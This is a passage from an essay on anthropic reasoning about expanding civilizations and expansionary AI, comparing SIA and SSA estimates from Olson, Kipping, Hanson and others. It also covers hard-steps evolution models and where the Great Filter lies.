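With X = 10, our situation has a chance of about one in 22,000 if survival counts as evidence, and 74% if we take survival as given and fronts move at 0.99c. SIA does little to support a large X. Its extra factor of X favors one origin over a tenth of an origin, but by X = 10 the exponential far outweighs that factor.

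The first and third treatments agree if you already know how common human-stage civilizations are and are unsure only about q. Every hypothesis then implies the same number of civilizations before any displacement, so SIA also gives exp(−X). An objector who counts survival as ordinary evidence is therefore reasoning as SIA recommends for someone in that position.

### Survival under SSA

The second treatment is what SSA gives if the reference class contains only human-stage civilizations that exist today in unreached places. Kipping finds that we can infer little from SSA if our only evidence is that we exist in an untouched region. In an infinite universe, some empty pockets remain even if fronts have filled 99.999% of space. Habitable planets would survive only in those pockets, so finding ourselves in one would be no surprise. Our existence in an untouched region is therefore consistent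 with both a nearly empty universe and a nearly full one.

This requires at least some survivors. If the universe were no larger than the part we can see, X = 100 with fronts at 0.99c would leave none, so our existence would rule out that combination even under SSA. But space appears to be flat or very nearly flat, which suggests that the universe is much larger and possibly infinite.

The choice of reference class is a bigger problem. The second treatment leaves out whatever lives in the occupied regions, including the AIs. Suppose that AIs can be observers, that they belong in our reference class, and that each occupied place contains as many observers as a surviving civilization would have had. Then the share of all observers who live in an unreached place under a silent sky is exp(−X), the same as if survival were ordinary evidence. If there are more AIs than that, our position is even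 more surprising.

So the hiding argument needs a reason to leave AIs out of the reference class. If they have no experiences, that is reason enough. If they do, someone could still restrict the class to civilizations at our stage, but SSA does not require this.

### What our date adds

Besides knowing that we exist, we know that we appeared about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Olson used that date in his 2015 estimates. He assumed that our arrival time is fairly typical of his reference class, which is all human-stage civilizations that ever arise in galaxies no expander has taken over.

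If expansion fronts fill the universe early, they prevent later civilizations from arising. The number of civilizations reaching the human stage at time t is proportional to F(t)g(t), where F(t) is the relative rate at which they would do so in untouched space and g(t) is the share of space still untouched. A high origin rate makes g(t) fall early, so most human-stage civilizations appear before we do. Olson chose a value for how late we are relative to the average and solved for the origin rate that would produce it.

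In his baseline model without any expanders, the average arrival time is 14.9 billion years, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion. That would make us slightly early, which is unsurprising. The table below shows the results when he adds expanders. The values of X and the occupied shares are calculated from his expected numbers of visible civilizations.

| Our arrival compared with similar civilizations | Share of the universe now occupied | X at 0.5c | X at 0.9c |
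|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3% | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| One standard deviation late | 37% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Two standard deviations late | 81% | 14 | 2.3 |

The date limits the occupied share of the universe, which depends on X and v only through Xv³. For fronts close to light speed, limiting that share is almost the same as limiting X. At 0.99c, a date two standard deviations late corresponds to an X of about 1.7.

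This is a serious problem for the larger values of X in the hiding argument. In the earlier example with X = 10 and fronts at 0.99c, most surviving civilizations saw nothing, but that example counted only civilizations that exist today. By a rough calculation with Olson's model, fewer than one in 100,000 civilizations in the whole class would arise as late as we did. This supports the worry of one of Lewis's commenters that we would be extraordinarily late if X = 10.

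A weaker form of the argument still holds. If we are two standard deviations late and the expansion fronts move at 0.99c, AI could occupy four-fifths of the universe and the remaining observers would still have a 95% chance of seeing a silent sky.

In 2018 Olson proposed a simpler upper limit on plausible origin rates, which he did not offer as his best guess. He chose the origin rate at which untouched space is disappearing fastest today, which gives Xv³ = 1 and an occupied share of 63%. We would then be among the last 7% to 10% of human-stage civilizations, depending on the model of F(t).

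Both methods require a model of how often civilizations would arise in the distant future, since those civilizations also belong to the reference class. That frequency depends on whether planets of long-lived red dwarfs can support advanced life, which nobody knows. If they can, F(t) might stay nearly flat for another ten trillion years. We would then be extremely early unless something, such as expanders taking the available space, prevents most later civilizations from arising. Hanson and colleagues therefore think expanders are common.

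Using the date also means that if gamma-ray bursts or similar disasters made the early universe hostile to life, we could, surprisingly, expect to see more civilizations. In the most extreme version of Olson's model of such disasters, with fronts at half light speed and humanity at the average arrival time, the expected number of visible civilizations rises from 0.24 to 0.75. With fewer civilizations before us, we can be average only if expanders soon prevent more of those that would have come after us. This reasoning is a form of the Doomsday argument, so anyone who distrusts that argument should distrust this result too.

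### Tegmark and Bostrom's bound

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom also used a date to get around the problem that observers exist only where life has survived. They wanted to know how often planets like ours are destroyed by outside disasters, including particle collisions that trigger vacuum decay and "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race". They pointed out that the Earth's survival for about four billion years proves very little by itself. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observers would live in a region that had escaped.

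This had practical consequences. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, a safety report argued that cosmic rays would already have caused any disaster the collider could cause. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) notes that the collider ran for five years on the basis of this report before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and corrected its flaw.

Their solution starts from the Earth's formation about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose disasters sterilize any region of space at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. The share of regions still intact after time t is exp(−t/τ). If f(t) is the formation rate of habitable planets, then the dates at which observers find that their planets formed are distributed in proportion to

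f(t) exp(−t/τ).

If disasters struck a region once per billion years on average, it would be about 60 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as at 9.1 billion years, when the Earth formed. Most observers should then live on planets much older than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude from the Earth's late formation that τ, the average time between disasters, is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

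Kipping therefore agrees with Tegmark and Bostrom about survival. Their conclusions differ because Kipping considers what follows if we know only that we survived, whereas Tegmark and Bostrom also use a date that could have been different.

Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected to the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. If a disaster destroys only planets that already exist, then a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer the risk from its formation date. The date matters only if an early disaster also prevents habitable planets from forming later. Kent doubted that colonizing robots would stay in a region for aeons waiting for a planet to form. In the revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him and base the bound on vacuum decay, which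 does destroy a region permanently.

Kent's objection would apply to robots that raid planets and leave. It is much weaker against expansionary AI, which stays and takes over the matter it reaches, including the gas that might have formed later planets.

The bound is still too loose to limit expansionary AI much. At τ = 2.5 billion years, disasters could have sterilized 99.6% of the universe by now. Olson's limits are tighter because he doesn't assume a constant rate. Civilizations need billions of years to arise, and the volume they expand into then grows faster and faster, so arriving slightly later makes a large difference. Tegmark and Bostrom mention a similar point, which they credit to Jordi Miralda-Escudé. If bubbles start at random and spread at light speed, the surviving share falls as exp(−(t/τ)⁴) in simple models of the universe, which gives a stronger bound.

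They also note that destruction spreading slower than light would appear as dark spheres in the sky. This repeats the visibility objection and has the same weakness for fronts moving at close to light speed.

### What SIA predicts about the sky

In 2020 Olson replaced SSA with SIA and found that if fronts move at a fraction v of the speed of light, the probability that we can see at least one is 1 − v³.

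He started with a prior for the origin rate that gives equal weight to every power of ten, which makes the prior density for X proportional to 1/X. Before we look at the sky, the number of observers in our situation is proportional to X exp(−Xv³), because more origins imply more civilizations like ours but also fewer places left for them. Multiplying by the prior cancels the X, and the resulting probability density is

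v³ exp(−Xv³).

For any given X, the chance that we see nothing is exp(−X(1 − v³)). Averaging this over all values of X gives

∫ v³ exp(−Xv³) exp(−X(1 − v³)) dX = v³ ∫ exp(−X) dX = v³,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The chance of seeing at least one front is therefore 1 − v³, or 27% at 0.9c. The average value of X is 1/v³, so the expected number of visible fronts is 1/v³ − 1, which is 7 at 0.5c and 0.37 at 0.9c. A perfect survey of 35% of the sky would have a 71% chance of finding one at 0.5c and a 12% chance at 0.9c.

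Suppose astronomers search the whole sky and find nothing. Multiplying by the chance of that result gives X a probability density of exp(−X), whatever the expansion speed. X then has a 95% chance of being below 3 and about a 0.005% chance of exceeding 10.

All the ways of counting our existence or our date as evidence therefore put X at no more than a few, at least for fast fronts. They differ in how small X could be. If we treat survival as ordinary evidence or use SSA with our date, X could be as tiny as, say, 10⁻⁵⁰, and how likely that is depends on the prior. Olson considered a prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten down to an origin rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It gives about a 0.1% chance that the true rate is within a factor of ten of his 2018 upper limit. Under SIA, the same prior gives a 90% chance, before we look at the sky, that the rate is at least a tenth of that limit.

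Under SIA, therefore, a silent sky is not a reason to think that the universe will stay empty. Even after a perfect search that found nothing, Olson's formula predicts that expanders will eventually fill about 95% of the universe if they move at 0.5c and 99% at 0.9c. They would either not have started yet or not have come into view.

### Kipping's peak

Kipping used the same trade-off to find which occupied share SIA favours most. In his model, the number of observers like us is proportional to λ exp(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which expansions start in each galaxy and k depends on their speed and how long they have been possible. This number is largest when kλ = 1, because lower rates produce fewer civilizations and higher rates leave too little room for them. At that peak, the occupied share is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

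This matches the 63% in Olson's upper limit, but Olson's figure is the point beyond which we would look suspiciously late, whereas Kipping's is the most favoured value before anyone looks at the sky. Taking the silent sky into account moves the peak to X = 1, where the occupied share is 12% for fronts moving at 0.5c, 52% at 0.9c and 62% at 0.99c. The peak also depends on assuming that observers like us become more common in proportion to expansions, which would be wrong if q varied.

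Kipping adds that SIA tacitly supports the idea of expanding civilizations. Without them, SIA would favour a universe crowded with life, which seems to conflict with the silence. Something would have to limit the number of observers, and expansion would do so if it prevented later civilizations from arising. He acknowledges that other mechanisms could too. For example, if only a small fraction of civilizations expand, human-stage civilizations could be common without filling the universe.

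### What SIA does to the expansion fraction and to speed

Olson and Ord worked out how far SIA should shift our estimates of q and v. They write γ for the rate at which human-stage civilizations arise, so that the origin rate is α = γq and X = γqs, where s is the constant of about 1,268 from Olson's model. The number of observers in our situation is then proportional to

γ exp(−γqv³s).

They too gave equal prior weight to every power of ten of γ, which cancels the factor of γ in front. Adding up over all values of γ gives

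∫ exp(−γqv³s) dγ = 1/(qv³s).

If P(q) and P(v) are your original probability distributions for the expansion fraction and the speed, SIA changes them to

P(q)/q and P(v)/v³,

rescaled so that each adds up to one. Lower values gain weight because they let more human-stage civilizations arise before fronts fill the universe. Halving q allows γ to be twice as high for the same amount of expansion, and halving v allows it to be eight times as high.

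SIA strongly favors slow expansion. If you start with even odds between a maximum expansion speed of 0.1c and one of 0.9c, SIA multiplies the odds in favor of the slower speed by 729, so you should be 99.9% confident in it.

A silent sky pushes the other way, because slow fronts should be visible. If a search would catch a share φ of the expansions in view and finds none, the adjusted distribution for speed becomes

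P(v) / (v³ + φ(1 − v³)).

With a perfect search, φ is 1 and the denominator is 1 at every speed, so the result equals your original estimate. The next table applies this formula to the same two hypotheses.

| Share of visible expansions the search would catch | Probability of 0.1c after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 35% | 70% |
| All | 50% |

Olson and Ord leave open what share existing data would have detected. The share could be small, because most waste-heat searches cover only nearby galaxies. If so, SIA would still count heavily against fast fronts. This is a problem for the hiding argument, because someone who accepts SIA can use speed to explain the silence only after astronomers have shown that the sky is silent out to great distances.

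A search that finds nothing doesn't change the estimate of q, the expansion fraction. Multiplying by the chance that a perfect search finds nothing changes the integral to 1/(qs), which removes v³ but keeps the same dependence on q. If you were evenly divided between an expansion fraction of 50% and one of 1%, SIA would make you 98% confident in the lower one, and a silent sky wouldn't change that. Only if our civilization actually started to expand would you return to your original estimate, and by then it would be too late for that estimate to serve as a warning.

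Olson and Ord interpret this as an increase in humanity's existential risk. If expansion requires passing several independent tests that every civilization faces, SIA lowers the estimated chance of passing each one. But a takeover by expansionary AI counts as an expansion, so SIA lowers the estimated risk of that disaster and shifts the danger to disasters that leave nothing expanding. Grace had already argued this from a different model.

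The size of these shifts depends on the prior for γ. The formulas require a prior that ranges from extremely rare civilizations to fairly common ones. Someone who starts out certain that human-stage civilizations are too rare for fronts to matter much would barely change P(q) and P(v).

Olson and Ord suggest a test. If SIA is right, projects to build fast spacecraft, such as Breakthrough Starshot's planned probes at 0.2c, should run into surprising difficulties. If much higher speeds prove practical, something is wrong with either SIA or the model of expanding civilizations. The test is useful but not decisive, because a good enough search of the sky would remove the prediction, and a probe that survives a trip to a nearby star may not survive one between galaxies.

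### Cook's comparison of the rules

In 2022 Tristan Cook compared the rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. "Grabby" civilizations expand at a substantial fraction of light speed and visibly change the regions they control. Cook's model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps in evolution, how long planets can stay habitable, the fraction of civilizations that expand, and how fast they do so.

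Cook updated on our arrival date and on the Earth's past and remaining habitable time. He then ran the calculation twice, once assuming that no grabby civilization is in our past light cone and once assuming only that we are outside any such civilization's territory. This separates the two observations that Lewis had combined.

Under SIA, Cook finds we should be almost certain that many grabby civilizations will exist in our future light cone, the region that something leaving Earth today could influence. Under SSA, with a reference class of civilizations that have not started expanding, he is about 85% confident that there will be none. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used SSA with the same reference class and reached the opposite conclusion.

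The SSA result depends heavily on the prior for how long planets can remain habitable. If it is certain that planets of stars longer-lived than the sun can support advanced life, Cook's answer reverses and grabby civilizations become likely. When he adds the inhabitants of grabby civilizations to the reference class, SSA favours the lowest possible expansion speed, because faster expansion creates more observers unlike us.

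Of the worlds Cook simulated, the same one fits our observations best under both SIA and SSA. In that world, about 2.5% of civilizations like ours become grabby, and grabby civilizations already control 22% of the universe. Their light has reached 35% of the universe, so they are visible from about one in six of the places they have not reached. SSA still puts more probability on our being alone, because worlds in which we are alone have a high enough prior probability to outweigh the better fit.

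Cook also tried avoiding anthropic probabilities altogether by using anthropic decision theory, which Armstrong proposed in 2011. Under this theory, you choose how to act given that people in identical situations will make the same choice, and the right choice depends on your values. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should act as if grabby civilizations are almost certain to exist in our future light cone, while someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there are probably none. This may be useful for making decisions, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how common such civilizations are.

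### How far to trust SIA

SIA avoids some of the problems with SSA. It doesn't require us to choose a reference class or assume that we arrived at a typical time, and its results about our own sky don't depend on a model of the distant future. Under SIA, unlike under SSA, assuming the early universe was more hostile to life doesn't increase the number of expanders we should expect to see.

Olson suspects that these advantages have a drawback. The result 1 − v³ does not depend on the history of planet formation, the details of cosmology or the limits of the prior, as long as the prior is broad enough. Even if the prior for the origin rate covered 10¹²² powers of ten, SIA would narrow it to about three. Our existence at one date in one untouched galaxy seems too little evidence to remove so much uncertainty.

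Bostrom makes a similar objection with a "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA and keeps betting on theories with more observers while experimental evidence against them accumulates. The objection is weaker here because the observers must live in untouched galaxies, and too much expansion would remove them. SIA therefore leads to a modest origin rate rather than an enormous one, though it is strange that accepting SIA should make us confident the rate isn't much lower.

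It is also hard to decide what to count. Kipping notes that newer versions of SIA count moments of experience instead of observers. Counting this way, a rough version of his calculation favours high origin rates and a universe that is about to fill up, but he warns that a proper one must include the lifetimes of stars and civilizations.

Olson considers SIA the weakest link in his own argument and would not be very surprised if SSA or some other rule proved more suitable. But rejecting SIA would mainly remove the reason to think that X is close to 1. To defend a value like 10 or 100, someone would also have to disregard our date and exclude the AIs from the reference class.

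## How rare expansionary AI must be, and where that puts the Great Filter

Our past light cone contains billions of galaxies but can hold at most a few dozen origins of expansionary AI, at any expansion speed that seems practical, so almost no planet produces one. Two recent models help show how strict this limit is. How much of the Great Filter lies ahead of us also depends on what share of civilizations like ours go on to expand.

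### Hard steps

Hanson and colleagues start from an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the sun's expected lifetime. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star, so he doubted that the two would match so closely by chance. If intelligent life usually took much less time to evolve than a star lasts, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few lucky ones tend to produce it late, because they need most of the available time. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that our evolution included one or two very improbable *hard steps*.

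Suppose a hard step has the same tiny chance of happening in every million years. The chance that it has happened by time T is then proportional to T. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by T is proportional to

Tⁿ.

With six hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers have used the same formula since the 1950s, because a cell usually turns cancerous only after several rare mutations.

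On planets where every step succeeds, the gaps between steps tend to be about equal, and the time left after the last step tends to be about as long as each gap. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n, the number of steps. They give Earth a habitable window of about 5.4 billion years, with some 1.1 billion remaining, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. For the chance that advanced life arises somewhere in a region as large as a galaxy, they use a power of six and consider three to twelve plausible.

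### Why humans look early

If the power law is right, we have appeared surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as ours would be a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Nearly all advanced life should therefore arise around long-lived stars in the distant future.

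Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1% of advanced civilizations, for almost any values of the other quantities. Their explanation is that expanding civilizations fill the universe, which sets a deadline for others to appear.

The obvious alternative is that planets of small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, perhaps because of stellar flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like ours. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, for example, and most of these problems would matter less there. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that such planets produce technological civilizations. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, then with six hard steps we would be among roughly the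 first 10% of civilizations, which is only mildly surprising.

### A universe that is half full

The model has three parameters: a power n, a constant k, and the speed at which civilizations expand. The chance that an expanding civilization has arisen in a given region by date t grows as (t/k)ⁿ, where k sets how common such civilizations are. All of them expand at the same speed, and none arises in space that another has already occupied. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history and the speed from the silent sky.

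To find k, they treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations begin. They think our date counts even though we haven't expanded and may never do so. They compare this to judging an unfamiliar planet's gravity from how high you could probably jump, which gives a useful estimate even if you never jump.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations now occupy 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The same calculation gives an estimate of when our descendants might meet another expanding civilization.

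The figure of 40–50% comes almost entirely from the assumption that our date is typical. In a universe that fills up, many newcomers appear while it is filling, so a typical one finds much of it already occupied. If expanders are so rare that the universe never fills, there is no filling time to infer from our date. The only argument against that possibility is that it leaves our early arrival unexplained, and that argument is only as strong as the case for hard steps.

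### The dispute over hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared late because the Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals or humans, and became fit for each in turn as life and geology slowly changed it.

The best evidence for hard steps is that the main candidates seem to have happened only once. These include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. But an event can look unique without being improbable. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors captured photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae had done the same. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species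 in the group. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

The first organisms to make a breakthrough may prevent it from happening again, either by filling the niche or by changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life first appeared. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

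Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts much of the point about the environment but keeps the hard steps. He adds long delays after some of them, during which the planet has to change before the next step is possible. The expected date of the last of n steps is then

(n tₕ + Δ) / (n + 1),

where tₕ is the planet's habitable lifetime and Δ is the total delay. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable lifetime, which suggests four steps if there were no delays. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to between two and three, including the appearance of humans. Watson thinks the earlier ones were probably oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

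The earliness argument could survive this change. With only two hard steps, Hanson and colleagues still place us among roughly the first 8–12% if planets can stay habitable for 20 billion years, and earlier if they can last longer. The argument would be much weaker if Mills and colleagues were right, because a long-lived planet would no longer have an enormous advantage over ours.

Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, they should find almost no planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life. If there were no hard steps, most inhabited planets that stay habitable long enough should develop such atmospheres. Watson warns that some processes that don't involve life also produce oxygen, so astronomers should look for methane alongside it.

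### Kipping's simpler model

Kipping avoids the dispute by leaving evolution out of his model. The model has a *spawn rate* λ (how often each galaxy produces an expansion front), a front speed, and a start date before which no galaxy produces a front. After that date, the spawn rate is constant.

A galaxy remains free only if it hasn't produced a front itself and none has arrived from elsewhere. The occupied share of galaxies is therefore

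1 − exp(−X_self − X_wave),

where X_self is the average number of fronts the galaxy would have produced by now and X_wave is the average number that would have reached it from outside.

Kipping considers two start dates. Astronomers have found small planets around a star about 11 billion years old, so rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years we took to appear on Earth gives a cautious start date of 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. He prefers 4.5 billion years, which leaves no time for the first planets to form unless evolution sometimes runs faster than it did here. The true date may well lie in between.

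With the cautious start and fronts at 0.1c, half the universe is occupied today if one galaxy in 240,000 has ever produced a front. With a start at 4.5 billion years, one in a million is enough. For fronts close to the speed of light, the figure drops to one in a billion, because a front ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume.

### Why the universe fills abruptly

Space fills quickly because old fronts keep growing while new ones appear. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a front that began a time s ago has covered a volume of (4π/3)u³s³, where u is its speed. Adding up the fronts that could have begun at any moment over a period T gives

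X_wave = (π/3) N λ u³ T⁴,

where N is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. One factor of T comes from the growing number of fronts, and the other three come from their growing size.

If fronts never left their home galaxies, the occupied share would rise from 10% to 90% as the total time grew about 22-fold. With the T⁴ law, the same rise requires time to grow only 2.2-fold. Cosmic expansion makes the rise somewhat more gradual, because early fronts gain comoving distance faster than later ones. For a matter-dominated universe with fronts starting very early, Kipping finds that X_wave grows as T², which requires time to grow 4.7-fold. The rise is more abrupt than either in the model of Hanson and colleagues, because the origin rate also increases steeply. With their power of six, the universe goes from 10% to 90% occupied while its age grows by a factor of about 1.6.

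The transition is also narrow if we hold the date fixed and change the spawn rate. Suppose half the universe is occupied today. A spawn rate ten times higher would have filled 99.9% of it, and one ten times lower would have filled only 7%. Our uncertainty about the rate covers many more than these two powers of ten, so a half-full universe would be something of a coincidence unless there is a reason for us to live at about that time, as Hanson and colleagues believe.

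In the formula, the occupied share rises smoothly on both sides of 50%, with no threshold there. Centauri Dreams therefore goes too far when it compares the change to boiling water and describes 50% as a threshold beyond which filling runs away.

Kipping notes that the spawn rate must be around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to be compatible with our existence, and compares this to the apparent fine-tuning of physical constants. The comparison seems strained, as he partly concedes. Unlike a physical constant, a chance that depends on many unlikely events in a row has an obvious reason to be tiny, as Hanson's eleven steps illustrate.

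### The three models on one scale

Olson counts origins per unit of volume, while the other two models count them per galaxy. To compare them, we can find the rate per galaxy that would leave half the universe occupied today. The table below uses Kipping's galaxy density, about 290,000 galaxies in a cube a billion light-years on a side. Hanson and colleagues also count smaller galaxies and get seven times as many, so we must multiply their rates per galaxy by seven to match.

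| Model | When fronts begin | Rate at 0.1c | Rate at 0.5c | Rate near c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kipping, early start | Steadily since 4.5 billion years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Kipping, late start | Steadily since 7.3 billion years | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Olson | Following planet formation after a delay (peak rate) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
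| Hanson and colleagues, power of six | Increasingly often (today's rate) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

All rates are per galaxy per billion years. Kipping published the first two figures in the 0.1c column, and the rest are calculated from the three models. The Olson row uses Olson and Ord's multiplier of about 1,268 for converting an origin rate into X.

At any given speed, the highest rate is about 43 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from timing. In Kipping's model, many fronts have had nine billion years to grow, so a few can fill the space. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, most fronts are young and small, so it takes more of them.

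The same effect appears within Olson's work. If we arrived two standard deviations late and fronts move at 0.9c, he needs a peak rate of 0.0013 origins per cubic billion light-years per billion years, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per galaxy. The required rate nearly doubles if gamma-ray bursts held back life in the early universe.

Expansion speed affects the rates far more than the choice of model does, since going from 0.1c to nearly c divides every rate by a thousand. But even the highest rate in the table is only about five origins per million galaxies per billion years.

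### How many origins a silent sky allows

Half-full universes are useful for comparing models, but what we want to know is how many origins are compatible with a silent sky. Suppose that we take our survival as given and that astronomers would notice every front in view. The average number of visible fronts is X(1 − v³), with v as a fraction of light speed. A silent sky starts to become surprising when this average passes one, so a rough limit is

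X ≈ 1 / (1 − v³).

At the limit, surviving observers have a 37% chance of seeing nothing.

| Speed of the front | Origins allowed in our past light cone | Peak rate in Olson's model | Share of the universe occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | About 1 | One per 320 million galaxies per billion years | 13% |
| 0.9c | About 4 | One per 99 million | 93% |
| 0.99c | About 34 | One per 11 million | Almost all |

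The limit depends on what chance of a silent sky we accept, and accepting 5% could triple the allowed numbers. But stops and detours between galaxies would slow a front of 0.99c ships to about 0.976c, which cuts the allowed number from 34 to 14. The last row also holds only if we ignore the date of our arrival. Including it limits X to about two at 0.99c, even if we arrived two standard deviations late.

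Even for someone who ignores the date, raising X from 1 to 34 only increases the allowed peak rate from about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ per star per billion years. That increase is small compared with the size of the filter, so nearly all the improbability remains, and fast fronts don't explain it.

### From the expansion fraction to the filter's location

The number of origins limits how often civilizations expand, but not how often they reach our stage. If a fraction q of human-stage civilizations expand, X origins imply X/q human-stage civilizations.

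If nearly all human-stage civilizations produce expansionary AI, so that q is close to 1, they must be almost as rare as fronts. Even with fronts moving at 0.99c and the most generous limit in the table, there would be only about 34 such civilizations among billions of galaxies. Almost all of the filter would lie before our stage, in the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells or some other early step.

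Hanson made the same inference in a letter responding to the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, who had suggested that we can't infer the chances of the same thing happening on other planets from our appearance on this one. He argued that since no other planet in the Galaxy has visibly gone beyond our stage, a lower limit on the chance that a planet at our stage does so puts an upper limit on the chance that a planet gets this far.

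A smaller q allows more human-stage civilizations. How much it moves the filter can be measured against the filter's total size. Kipping's figure for a half-full universe with fronts near light speed is one galaxy in a billion. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is one star in 10²⁰, so the whole filter is a factor of 10²⁰.

| Share of human-stage civilizations that expand (q) | Stars that produce a human-stage civilization | Filter before our stage | Filter after it |
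|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 1 in 10²⁰ | 20 powers of ten | None |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 19 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 16 | 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹¹ | 11 | 9 |

In the last row, a galaxy like ours would have produced about one human-stage civilization so far. More than half of the filter would lie ahead of us only if fewer than one such civilization in ten billion expanded. Slower fronts make the whole filter smaller (17 powers of ten at 0.1c), but they don't change how q divides it.

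Hanson and colleagues approach the same trade-off from the other side. They ask how many quiet civilizations there must be for each expanding one before we could expect to find any. With fronts at light speed, a power of six and quiet civilizations that last a million years, the ratio must be

- over 1,000 for even one to be active anywhere on our past light cone, where its light could be reaching us now;
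- over 10,000 for one ever to have existed in our Galaxy;
- over 10 million for one to be active in our Galaxy today.

In a Twitter poll on humanity's chances of expanding, the median answer implied a ratio of about 2.5, or a q of 40%. People that optimistic about expansion should expect searches for alien signals in our Galaxy to find nothing.

The thresholds for our Galaxy are probably too low. Hanson and colleagues count the Milky Way as 1,000 average galaxies, but Kipping estimates about a billion stars per cubic megaparsec (a cube 3.26 million light-years on a side). Combined with Hanson and colleagues' galaxy count, that estimate would give the Milky Way only as many stars as about seven average galaxies, and both thresholds would rise more than a hundredfold. It would then be even harder to have both a high q and neighbours in our Galaxy.

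We cannot tell from the silence alone which row of the table we are in. Olson noted in 2015 that his model was consistent with either obvious explanation, that advanced life is very rare or that nearly all of it chooses not to expand. SIA would favour a low q, but anyone who rejects SIA has to look for evidence about the early steps.

The dispute over hard steps therefore bears on where the Great Filter lies, as well as on why we appeared when we did. Mills and colleagues write that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, and they offer their criticism of the model as a reason to doubt the filter. But the filter can consist of anything that makes expansion unlikely, including a shortage of suitable planets or a disaster after our stage. If suitable planets are common and something like humans evolves fairly predictably on them, more of the filter must lie ahead of us. Finding many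 oxygen-rich planets with life would support the model Mills and colleagues propose and, if expansion is feasible at all, make our prospects look worse.

### Two different claims about AI

"AI is the Great Filter" and "AI is likely to end civilizations like ours" sound similar, but the silence bears on them very differently. Let d be the chance that a human-stage civilization's AI destroys it, and e the chance that an AI which has done this goes on to expand. Let h be the chance that a civilization which avoids this fate expands. Then

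q = de + (1 − d)h.

The silence limits the combination of q and the number of civilizations, but it doesn't limit d directly. For example, if e and h are both 50%, q is 50% whether AI destroys 1% of civilizations or 99% of them. We could then infer from an empty sky that human-stage civilizations are rare, but not how dangerous their AI is. This is why Lewis could imagine a nearly empty universe in which AI still destroyed nine civilizations out of ten.

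The silence does count against dangerous AI if such an AI is more likely to expand than its makers would have been. Suppose the AI always expands (e = 100%) and its makers would have expanded 10% of the time (h = 10%). Then q, the chance that a human-stage civilization leads to an expansion, is 91% if AI destroys nine civilizations in ten and 19% if it destroys one in ten. The silence is consistent with about five times as many human-stage civilizations in the second case as in the first.

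That difference matters a great deal to someone who already knows roughly how common those civilizations are, but very little to someone who spreads their belief evenly over many powers of ten. If, say, 20 powers of ten fit the silence in the dangerous case, about 20.7 fit it in the safer case, so without SIA the odds shift towards the safer case by only about 3%.

For AI to be the Great Filter, it would have to destroy almost every civilization and then almost never expand. If AI destroys 90% of civilizations and always shuts down afterwards, it accounts for one of the 20 powers of ten. Destroying 99.9% would account for three. To account for the nine powers of ten in the table's last row, AI would have to stop all but about one civilization in a billion, and the machines left behind would have to be just as unlikely to expand.
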